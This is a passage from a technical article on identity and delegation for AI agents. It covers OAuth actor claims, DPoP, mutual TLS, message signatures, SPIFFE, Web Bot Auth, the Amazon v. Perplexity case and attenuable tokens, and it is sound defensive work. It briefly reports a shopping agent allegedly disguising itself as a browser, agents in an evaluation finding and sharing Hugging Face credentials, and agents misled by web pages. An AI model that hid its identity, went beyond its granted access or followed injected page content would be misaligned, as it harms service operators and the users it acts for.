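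### Which actor counts

An actor claim can contain another actor claim. If Ana's payment agent exchanges the travel agent's token for its own, the server can list the payment agent as the current actor and nest the travel agent inside that entry as an earlier actor. The result looks like a list of parties for the airline to check one by one.

Section 4.1 of the standard rules that out. When a service decides whether to grant access, it must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". An airline that distrusts the travel agent therefore can't refuse the payment agent's request on the ground that the travel agent is listed as an earlier actor. The authorization server has to stop the travel agent earlier, when the travel agent asks for its own token. The booking system may still log the earlier actors, which could help if Ana disputes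 the charge, though nested entries are weak evidence in longer chains.

The rule limits what a service may consider, but it doesn't ensure that the service checks the current actor. Software normally ignores JWT claims it doesn't understand, so a booking system built before the airline adopted delegation would probably read "sub", check the scope and sell the ticket to Ana, treating the authorization server's delegation token as an impersonation token.

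The actor claim also identifies the party that the server issued the token for, which may not be the party presenting it. If someone steals a bearer token and uses it, the airline's log will show the travel agent as the actor, so the log entry doesn't prove that the agent made the request.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

Token Exchange starts from tokens that already exist, so it doesn't cover how Ana approves a particular agent. In the basic OAuth grant, she approves a client application, and one application may run many agents. Ana might want to let a company's travel agent, but not its shopping agent, use her airline account, and a consent screen that names only the company doesn't let her choose.

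Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a fix with two additions to the basic grant. In Ana's case it would work like this:

1. The travel agent tries to buy a ticket, and the booking system replies that it needs Ana's authorization. (The process can also begin without this challenge.)
2. The application sends Ana's browser to the authorization server. The link contains a new parameter, "requested_actor", which identifies the travel agent.
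3. The consent screen shows Ana which agent is asking, and she agrees.
4. The application exchanges the resulting code for an access token, as in a normal grant, but also sends an "actor_token" that authenticates the agent.
5. The server issues a token that identifies Ana, the application and the agent.

The actor token has the same name as in Token Exchange and a similar purpose, but here it accompanies an authorization code that Ana has just approved. Her approval is the main contribution, because with "may_act" an issuer can state that an agent is eligible to act for Ana without asking her.

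The proposal may go no further in this form. Its last version, 02, dates from August 2025 and expired in February 2026, and the IETF lists it as inactive. The OAuth working group had not adopted it, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. WorkOS still expects the proposal's main ideas, including consent for a named agent, to last.

A later proposal deals with what the finished token should look like. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to put them together. Developers use the actor claim differently in different kinds of token, and they have no common way to indicate what sort of party an actor is or whether a system supports the claim at all. The profile gives three identifiers fixed meanings:

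- "client_id" identifies the application registered with the authorization server.
- "sub" identifies the principal who authorized the action.
- "sub" inside "act" identifies the actor that is using the authorization.

For Ana's purchase, the three identifiers would be for the travel company's app, Ana, and the travel agent. Without the third, the airline might guess the agent from the app, and it would guess wrong if the app ran several agents.

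McGuinness also adds a machine-readable field called "sub_profile", which classifies an actor. An airline could use it to apply one rule to AI agents and another to a human assistant who books for Ana. McGuinness's profile also specifies how servers and services should process actor claims, and it uses an existing claim, "cnf", to tie a token to its holder's key. Services that check the key would reject a thief who has the travel agent's token but not its key, and who would otherwise appear in the log as the travel agent.

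The profile is at an early stage. Version 00, dated 30 April 2026, is an individual submission that expires on 1 November 2026. Its first page names the OAuth working group, but this isn't a sign of adoption, because anyone can address a draft to a group.

### Tokens for one service only

The "aud" field matters as much for agents as the actor claim. Suppose Ana's agent had one token that both the airline and a hotel would accept. A dishonest hotel could copy the token when the agent presented it and use it to buy airline tickets. If the agent has a separate token for each business, with that business named in its "aud" field, the airline will reject the hotel's token. Security engineers call this *audience restriction*. It fails if the airline doesn't check the field, or if the agent mistakenly sends the airline's token to the hotel, which could then use it at the airline.

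Agents often reach services through a tool server, a program that offers them actions such as "search flights" and carries them out on other services. The travel agent sends the tool server a token, and the tool server then has to contact the airline. The easy way is to forward the same token, a practice developers call *token passthrough*.

The authorization specification for the Model Context Protocol has forbidden token passthrough since June 2025. A tool server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not forward them to another service. The agent's software must name the tool server when it requests a token, so that the authorization server can set the right audience. If the tool server needs to call the airline's service, it must get a separate token from the airline's authorization server.

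The rule against passthrough matters even though Ana wanted the request to reach the airline. Passthrough works only if the airline accepts tokens issued for another service, which means giving up the check that stops the dishonest hotel. It can also make the airline's records wrong. The airline sees a token issued to Ana's agent and may log a direct request from the agent, even though the tool server composed the request and could have changed it. And if the tool server doesn't check tokens before forwarding them, a thief can use it to reach the airline with a stolen one.

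Token Exchange can provide the separate token. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a front-end server exchanges a user's token for another that works only at a back-end server and only for one minute. The front end sends no actor token, so the back end can identify only the user. The request is therefore still an impersonation, despite the audience restriction on the new token.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

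All these protocols assume the service is willing to deal with agents. Amazon wants to decide which agents may shop in its store. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find a product and buy it through her own Amazon account.

The case depended on how the software works. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. A separate Mondaq summary of the appeal ruling notes that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

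Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon also said that the companies had agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of AI shopping, and that Perplexity then resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The dispute was over an agent that acted as the user with the customer's permission but against Amazon's wishes.

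Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, and that the customers' permission made no difference.

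On appeal, Perplexity argued that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that the Assistant is more than a passive part of a browser because it takes instructions from Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity should be held responsible for the Assistant's actions.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction against Perplexity. It held that the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon, because the law applies to a person who gains access and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.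 They limited the holding to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

In the terms of the 1992 logic, the appeals court saw a single party, the customer, using a tool. The district court had seen a second party that needed both her permission and Amazon's. The appeals ruling fits better with how Comet works, since an agent in the customer's browser uses her connection and session. But it doesn't solve Amazon's practical problem, which is that it would still have only the customer's name in a disputed purchase.

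A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which could move the legal risk onto customers. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not liable. Customers who have agreed to terms that forbid unapproved agents might be in breach when they use one, even if the agent does what they asked.

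On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

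The evening before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar objections, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon's spokesperson argued that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as online travel agencies do with airlines.

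In the Perplexity case, a federal judge in California dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The ruling doesn't decide who is right on the remaining claims.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable for security and for resolving disputes, for the same reasons that Ana's airline would want to know about her travel agent. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, and Amazon has commercial reasons to block some agents. Perplexity, which has its own commercial reasons, argued that Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

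A delegation token would identify the agent to Amazon, but it wouldn't resolve this conflict. If Amazon runs the authorization server, it can refuse to issue tokens to any agent, including Perplexity's, even when the customer has approved it. A company that expects its agent to be refused has a reason to keep using the customer's logged-in session, where Amazon sees only the customer.

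## How an agent proves its own identity

Suppose the airline accepts agents and Ana's travel agent is willing to identify itself. Because a thief could also send the travel agent's name, the agent has to prove that it holds a particular private key and that this key belongs to the travel agent. The airline can check the first claim with a little arithmetic. To accept the second, it needs someone it trusts to have confirmed whose key it is.

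Any program can generate a key pair in a moment and sign a request with it. The signature will be valid, but an airline that receives the request can't tell from the signature who runs the program.

Many organisations don't yet give their agents their own identities. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation. Members of the group that wrote it report that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the records attribute those decisions to the adjusters.

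### Bearer and sender-constrained tokens

A bearer token, like the ones stolen from Drift, proves neither claim. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with it, but members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents to use. Such tokens are almost as dangerous as permanent keys.

Agents can also pass credentials to each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information, and that around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part.

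To make a token sender-constrained, the authorization server records a hash of the agent's public key in it, and the service checks that the caller has the matching private key.

This protection depends on how well the key is protected. If the travel agent keeps its private key in an ordinary file next to the token, a thief will take both. The OpenID Foundation recommends storing agents' secrets in protected hardware where available, including the secure chips in many consumer devices. Software can use such a chip to sign something but can't copy the key out of it. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can still get signatures from the chip, and a misled agent will sign a bad purchase itself.

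### DPoP, field by field

The usual way to tie an OAuth token to a key without changing the network connection is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, specify. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in September 2023. In Ana's case it works like this:

1. The travel agent generates a key pair.
2. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it attaches a *proof*, which is a small JWT that contains the public key and that the agent signs with the private one.
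3. The server checks the proof and issues a token that contains a hash of the public key, called a thumbprint.
4. The agent sends the token to the airline together with a new proof, and it makes another proof for every later request.

The token looks like the ones in earlier examples, with one extra claim, "cnf", short for confirmation:

```
"cnf": { "jkt": "thumbprint of the travel agent's public key" }
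```

The header and claims of the proof for the ticket purchase might look like this:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { the travel agent's public key }
}
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "address of the airline's ticket endpoint",
  "ath": "hash of the access token",
  "iat": 1791201000,
  "jti": "7d20e5c1a94b",
  "nonce": "random value chosen by the airline"
}
```

The "typ" field marks the JWT as a DPoP proof, so nobody can pass off another signed JWT as one, and "alg" identifies the signature algorithm. The airline verifies the signature with the public key in "jwk". Because the caller supplied that key, a valid signature alone doesn't show that the token was issued to the caller, so the airline also hashes the key and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token. As WorkOS explains, a thief who steals the token but not the private key can't produce a valid proof.

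The next three fields tie the proof to a particular use. "htm" is the HTTP method, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting, and "htu" is the address of the request without its query string (the part after a question mark). A proof made for reading Ana's bookings therefore won't work for buying a ticket. "ath" is a hash of the access token, so the proof can't be used with another token tied to the same key.

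The last three deal with replay, where somebody presents a valid proof again. "iat" is the time the agent made the proof, and the airline rejects the proof after a short period. Within that period, the airline stores each "jti" and refuses any it has already seen.

A server should store a proof's identifier for as long as it would accept the proof's timestamp. According to its documentation, the oid4pay implementation accepts an "iat" value up to 60 seconds before or after the server's time and stores each identifier for 60 seconds. If the agent's clock runs a minute fast, its proof stays acceptable for two minutes, but the server may delete the identifier after one. Someone could then replay the proof during the second minute unless another check caught it. A server with that tolerance should store identifiers for at least two minutes.

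The optional "nonce" keeps an attacker from stockpiling proofs for later, which checking the time can't prevent. Without it, an attacker who controls the travel agent for five minutes could have it sign a thousand proofs dated next week and use them then. The airline can reject a request that has no current nonce and reply with a random value that the attacker couldn't have known in advance. The agent includes this value when it tries again.

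The DPoP proof covers the request's method, its address without the query string, the token and the time. It doesn't cover the body or most of the headers. When the travel agent buys a ticket, the flight, fare type and price would normally be in the body. If somebody changes "refundable" to "non-refundable" there, the proof remains valid.

An outsider can't easily make that change, because the connection to the airline is encrypted. But at a large company the encryption often ends at a gateway, which passes the request on to other machines, and any of those could alter it. The omission also matters when Ana disputes the charge. The airline can use the proof to show that the holder of the agent's key submitted something to the ticket endpoint at 11:50 that morning, but not which ticket the agent asked for.

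### Mutual TLS and HTTP Message Signatures

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the website presents a certificate, a signed document that ties a public key to a name. In *mutual TLS* the caller presents one too, and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it has the private key. RFC 8705, from February 2020, applies this to OAuth. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token, and the airline checks that the certificate on the connection matches the hash.

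This also protects the request body, because tampering with data in transit breaks the connection. But the protection ends where the encryption ends. If that is at a gateway, the gateway has to pass on which certificate it received, and the booking system has to rely on that information. The agent also doesn't sign individual requests, so the airline has nothing it could later show to a third party as proof of what the agent ordered.

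HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024, let the agent sign the request itself. The agent chooses which parts to sign and lists them in a header:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:hash of the body:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
    "content-digest");created=1791201000;keyid="travel-agent-key"
Signature: sig1=:signature over the listed parts:
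```

Here the agent signs the request's method and full address, the header containing its access token, and a hash of the body. The airline recomputes the hash from the body it received and then checks the signature. If anybody has changed the fare type, the hashes will differ. The airline can keep the request and its signature and produce them a month later.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because a signature that covers only the method is valid under the standard but almost worthless. The airline therefore has to decide which parts of a request the signature must cover, and refuse requests whose signatures leave any out. The standard also doesn't specify how the airline should find the public key or decide whose it is.

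| Method | What ties the token to the key | Query string | Body | Signed record of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nothing | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| DPoP | Key thumbprint in the token | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Mutual TLS | Certificate hash in the token | Covered until the encryption ends | Covered until the encryption ends | No |
| HTTP Message Signatures | A separate rule, if the service has one | Covered if the agent signs it | Covered if the agent signs its hash | Yes, if the signature covers the body |

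A service can combine these methods. DPoP is a sensible minimum for reading Ana's bookings, where the main risk is token theft. For a purchase, the airline should ask for a signature over the request body, which could also name the delegation that the agent relies on.

### Finding out whose key it is

The airline cannot use any of these methods to confirm that the key belongs to the travel agent. The developer could register the public key by hand, which works for a few long-running programs but works badly for a company that starts thousands of copies of an agent each day and deletes each one when its task is done.

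*Workload identity* automates the process. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a process or a container (a packaged program with its own isolated environment). The best-known system, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), defines names and credentials for workloads, and the SPIRE software issues them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE and SPIRE together as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

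SPIRE gives a program its identity without the program first presenting a secret. Suppose the travel company runs the agent in its own data centre:

1. An administrator records which properties a process must have to receive the name "travel-agent". These might include the user account it runs under and the hash of its container image.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
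3. When the travel agent starts, it asks the local helper for an identity.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties. This is called *attestation*. The agent can't lie about them, because the answers come from the system underneath it.
5. If the properties match the record, the agent receives a credential with its name, either an X.509 certificate (the kind websites use) with a private key, or a signed JWT.
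6. The credential soon expires, by default after an hour for a certificate and five minutes for a JWT, and the agent gets a new one in the same way.

The agent can use the certificate for mutual TLS, which proves that it holds the private key and that the company's SPIRE server certified its name. The JWT also identifies the agent, but it is weaker because it is a bearer token, so a thief could use it until it expires.

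The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is addressing that gap. Its drafts define an identity token that contains the workload's public key, and a separate proof that the workload signs for each request, much as in DPoP. They also describe how to replace that proof with HTTP Message Signatures, which can cover the request body. Both options work through a gateway that terminates mutual TLS. The working group has adopted these documents, but they are still Internet-Drafts.

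Another draft, AIMS, applies the same ideas to AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as an individual submission that combines existing standards and adds credentials with two identities, as well as rules for managing an agent from creation to removal. Its security sections were still marked "TODO" when they reviewed it in April 2026. They consider SPIFFE itself ready for production and note that HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, now supports it directly.

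Their main reservation is that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". SPIRE can confirm that the process calling the airline runs the travel company's approved software, but not that the language model inside is following Ana's instructions or will act sensibly.

The airline must also decide whether to trust the travel company's SPIRE server, which could put any name on any key. This is easy within one company, because the same organisation runs everything. Between companies, according to the OpenID Foundation, people often rely on hand-made lists of approved parties, unsigned descriptions of services and manual registration of keys. The foundation recommends one of its own standards, OpenID Federation, in which authorities that both sides trust sign statements about which issuers are genuine and what they may vouch for. If any of these checks fails, the service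 should refuse the request and not fall back on an old key.

### Recognising agents on the public web

Most websites have no arrangement with the companies whose agents visit them. They have traditionally recognised automated visitors by network address or by the name in the program's "User-Agent" header. Anybody can copy the name, and many unrelated programs running in the same cloud can share an address.

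Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a standard place on its website. The agent signs its requests using HTTP Message Signatures and includes a "Signature-Agent" header that points to that website. The airline fetches the keys and checks the signature, which shows that the sender has a private key matching one the operator published. The airline can do this without having dealt with the operator before.

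The design identifies only the operator, so the airline would learn that one of the travel company's agents is calling, but not which one or for which customer. The 2025 drafts also let an agent sign only the name of the website it is visiting, the pointer to its keys, and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. Somebody who intercepted such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. That risk is tolerable if the airline is only deciding whether to show the agent its fares, but a purchase needs stronger protection.

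The IETF formed a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025. The main architecture draft, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, was still an individual submission that October, but companies were already using the method. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, began accepting the signatures in its programme for verified bots in July 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched the same month, signs its requests this way. In October, Amazon's cloud division offered the method as a preview in its browser for agents, and Visa announced a protocol for agent purchases that builds on it.

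Web Bot Auth would let Amazon's shop identify agents, as Amazon wants, but only if their operators are willing to sign requests. A website can trust a valid signature, but an unsigned request might come from a human, an old program or an agent that is avoiding identification.

### Enterprise agents and consumer agents

In a February 2026 NIST concept paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues proposed to focus on the easier case of agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. To the airline, Ana's travel agent is one of these external agents.

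The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST widened the project. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that one of NIST's early decisions was to include consumer uses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says NIST first wants basic requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing the delegation.

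*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for both settings. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should be involved when more is at stake. What the agent may do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter.

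A company can already apply much of this to its own agents. It can run SPIRE, refuse to issue tokens to processes that fail attestation, and require every internal service to check names and keys. The OpenID Foundation wants even agents on employees' laptops to use workload identity when they connect to company systems, instead of reusing the employee's open session.

The airline can't impose any of this on Ana. If her travel agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker can attest it internally and use Web Bot Auth to identify itself to the airline. If Ana runs the agent on her own laptop, there may be no company to vouch for it. The agent could still generate a key, and Ana could log in to the airline and approve that key for her account. The airline wouldn't know who wrote the program, but it would know that Ana had approved the key, which may be enough for buying a ticket.

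NIST warned in August that people will keep sharing their credentials unless such a process is at least as easy as giving the agent a password. It added that the FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that are tied to a user's identity, but that the work is at an early stage. NIST said in October that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, so the tenets are better read as design goals than as a description of what the airline can expect today.

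### Two copies of one agent

A name on a key is useful only if the airline knows what the name refers to. This is usually clear for a person, but software can be copied, edited and run by somebody else.

Suppose the travel company starts two copies of Ana's agent because the first seems slow, and both try to buy her a ticket. If the copies share a private key, the airline can tell from a valid signature only that one of them, or something else with the key, made the request. If each has its own key, the airline can tell them apart by their keys' thumbprints and block one without blocking the other.

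Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of an agent, but with SPIRE this depends on the configuration. An administrator's record usually describes a type of process, so every copy that matches it gets the same name. Matching copies on one machine can also receive the same certificate and key, though copies on different machines have different keys. To tell copies apart, a company has to give each one its own record or add some other identifier.

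Locking an agent's key in a hardware chip only partly prevents copies of the agent from using the key. Somebody who copies the agent to another computer can't take the key along, but two copies on the original computer can still both use the chip to sign.

Separate keys also don't stop Ana from ending up with two tickets. Each copy can prove that it is her travel agent, and each may buy the one ticket she asked for. To prevent this, the airline has to count purchases against Ana's permission, regardless of which copy makes them. Separate keys are more useful afterwards, when the travel company wants to find out which copy went wrong.

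### The same agent with a new prompt or model

Suppose the travel company replaces the language model behind the agent, or adds a line to its *system prompt* (the model's standing instructions) telling it to favour one hotel chain. The agent keeps its key and name, so the airline notices no difference when it checks the signature. The check only establishes that the same key is in use, so it can't detect changes to the model or its instructions.

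The OpenID Foundation warns that agents with the same model but different prompts can behave in fundamentally different ways, and that there is no standard way to represent the difference. An attacker might exploit this by getting a trusted agent's identity used in an untrusted setting. An agent can also change without an attacker being involved. According to Biometric Update, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities change while its level of trust stays the same.

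One remedy is for the company to make the configuration part of the agent's identity by including hashes of the system prompt and model version in its credential. SPIRE does something similar when it checks a container's hash, which would detect a new prompt packaged in the container but not one the agent downloads after it starts.

I would expect this remedy to work less well for agents than for ordinary programs.

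The travel company may rent its model from another firm and have no way to hash it. A *model card*, a developer's description of a model, doesn't help either, because it gives no cryptographic guarantee about which model is running, as Otsuka and colleagues note. Many prompts include the date or the customer's name, so their hashes would change constantly without any important change in the agent. And when a hotel page misleads the agent, both hashes still match because the system prompt and the model haven't changed.

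Otsuka and colleagues conclude from problems like these that agent identity has to be designed from first principles, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. According to Galluzzo, most respondents to NIST prefer to build on existing standards. The disagreement is partly about what an identity is for. Existing standards fall well short if an identity is supposed to predict what an agent will do, and it isn't clear that any credential could do this. A stable name works well for telling the airline whom to block, bill or question, and the model and prompt versions can go in a separate field that changes with each update. In February, Booth and colleagues asked which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or depend on the task.

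### An agent whose operator holds its key

If the travel agent runs on the travel company's servers, the company controls the agent's key and any program that can use it. An employee could sign a ticket order without running the language model, and the airline would see a valid signature, just as it would for a request from the agent.

So the signature shows that the travel company, or somebody with access to its systems, produced the request, but not that the model chose the flight or that Ana asked for one. Protected hardware won't change this, because the company decides what the hardware signs. Some processors, though, can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which code is inside. If the key were available only to that code, an employee would find it much harder to sign an order separately, but the airline would have to trust the processor's maker and know which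 code to expect.

For the airline, a signature that leads to the company is often good enough, because the company can pay a refund or appear in court and an agent can't. The signature is less useful to Ana if an employee placed the order and the company claims that her agent made a mistake. If she runs the agent on her own laptop, she controls the key, so she could order the $640 ticket herself, regret it, and blame the agent. The signature would look the same whether she or the agent placed the order.

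## Permissions that can only be narrowed

A key identifies the travel agent, and the scope of its credential limits what the agent may buy. If the travel agent gives part of the job to a payment agent, it shouldn't be able to pass on more authority than it has. *Attenuation* means adding restrictions to authority when passing it on, and never removing them.

### What the last agent may do

The last agent in a delegation chain may do only what every grant between it and Ana allows.

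Suppose Ana gives the travel agent the limits she stated, and the travel agent tells the payment agent to buy from one particular airline by Wednesday. The travel agent also mistakenly writes $700 instead of $600.

| | Ana's grant to the travel agent | The travel agent's grant to the payment agent | What the payment agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Search and buy | Buy | Buy |
| Airline | Any | One airline | That airline |
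| Destination | Lisbon | Any | Lisbon |
| Fare | Refundable | Any | Refundable |
| Price | At most $600 | At most $700 | At most $600 |
| Deadline | Friday | Wednesday | Wednesday |

The tighter limit applies in every row, so the mistake does no harm. If the travel agent had written "Porto" as the destination, no ticket would satisfy both grants, so the payment agent couldn't buy anything.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this. It describes a scope S by the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a list X of actions that the agent must not combine. Two scopes then combine as follows:

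```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2,  A1 ∩ A2,  D1 ∩ D2,  X1 ∪ X2)
```

Permissions combine by intersection, but prohibitions combine by union, because anything that either party forbids must stay forbidden. Ana might forbid her agent from both reading her passport number and sending email in the same task, and no later agent could lift that ban. The order of the links doesn't affect the result.

Designs handle the $700 differently. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) proposes a system for agents within one network, in which a central server computes the intersection and so disregards the excess. The server also intersects the result with the fixed privileges of every agent in the chain. In Prakash's agent identity protocol, a link that tries to widen its parent's permissions makes the whole token invalid. This draws attention to the faulty agent but prevents Ana from getting her ticket.

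A service can compute an intersection only if it can tell which of two limits is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this ranking a semantic ordering and notes that it depends on the domain. Prices are easy to order, but it is less obvious whether "refundable for a $50 fee" falls within "refundable", so the airline and the agents have to agree on that beforehand.

### Plain scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

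The oldest way to express a limit in OAuth is a scope string such as "tickets:buy". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a similar string, "files.read", doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents it concerns, who may receive them, how many calls the agent may make, or that the permission should end with the task.

Limits can also get lost when a system converts a policy into a token. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission accurately but issues a credential that permits sending mail without those limits. The mail service can then check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob.

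*Rich Authorization Requests*, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in May 2023, replaces the string with a structured description. The agent sends a field called "authorization_details" when it asks for Ana's approval. For her ticket it might contain this:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "airline_ticket_purchase",
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "passenger": "ana",
    "destination": "LIS",
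    "refundable": true,
    "quantity": 1,
    "max_price": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "600.00" },
    "buy_by": "2026-10-09"
  }
]
```

The standard defines the "type" and "actions" fields, but the airline would have to define this type and the other fields. The authorization server can show Ana the details on the consent screen. It passes the details she approves to the booking system, either in the token or when the booking system looks the token up.

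An airline may ignore an extra "max_price" claim in a JWT, but an authorization server that follows RFC 9396 must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. The travel agent then finds out before the purchase that the server can't handle the limit.

A structured request can enforce only the limits that somebody thought to include. Ana's instruction didn't name a passenger because the ticket was obviously for her, but without a "passenger" field in the request, a stranger who misled her agent could have the ticket issued in his own name.

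These details are also fixed once the authorization server issues the token. To give the payment agent a $580 limit, the travel agent has to request another token from the server.

### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

A *macaroon* is a token that its holder can restrict without the issuer's help. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced the format in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of plain-text restrictions called *caveats*, and a short signature.

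The signature comes from an HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key. Only someone with the key can feasibly compute the HMAC of a message, and the result doesn't reveal the key.

Let K be a secret that only the airline's authorization server has. The server makes Ana's token by computing a chain in which each result becomes the key for the next step:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 7f3a")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = buy")
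s2 = HMAC(s1, "price <= 600")
```

The travel agent receives the three pieces of text and s2, but not K, s0 or s1. To add a caveat for the payment agent, it uses s2 as the key:

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "price <= 580")
```

It sends the payment agent all four pieces of text and s3. It keeps its own copy with s2, so it can still use the wider permission or pass it to another agent.

Suppose the payment agent wants to remove the $580 caveat. It can delete the text, but the remaining three pieces need the signature s2, and the agent has only s3. Computing s2 from s3 would require recovering an HMAC key from its output, which is infeasible. The agent can't remove the $600 caveat from the middle either, because it would need s1 to compute a new final signature. It can add "price <= 5000", but this has no effect because the earlier caveats still apply.

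When the airline receives the token, it recomputes the chain from K and the text and compares the last result with s3. If they match, nobody has removed or altered a caveat. The airline then checks whether the requested ticket satisfies every caveat.

The main weakness of macaroons is that this check requires K. Anyone who has K can compute a valid signature for any list of caveats, including an empty one, so every verifier could forge tokens, as Prakash points out. That hardly matters if the airline issues tokens only for its own booking system. But if a hotel also needs K to check the same tokens, it can forge ones that the airline will accept. The airline also can't use a macaroon to convince a third party that its authorization server set the $600 limit, because anyone who could check the macaroon could have made it.

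Veski and colleagues keep the secret on their central server, and each service asks that server to check a token before acting. This stops services from forging tokens, but it means that only narrowing a token works offline.

They report that adding a caveat takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for narrowing a token through OAuth Token Exchange. But a complete request in their prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language models accounted for about 10 seconds of that. Faster narrowing would make little difference to Ana today, though it might matter in a system with much faster models and long chains.

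### Public keys and logical rules

*Biscuit*, an open-source token format now at the Eclipse Foundation, lets a service check a token without being able to forge one. It replaces the chained HMAC with a chain of public-key signatures:

1. The authorization server writes a first block with Ana's permissions and a fresh public key, and signs the block with its own private key. It gives the travel agent the block together with the private key that matches the fresh public one.
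2. To narrow the token, the travel agent writes a second block with its restrictions and another fresh public key. It signs this block with the private key it received.
3. It sends the payment agent both blocks and the newest private key, but not the earlier one.
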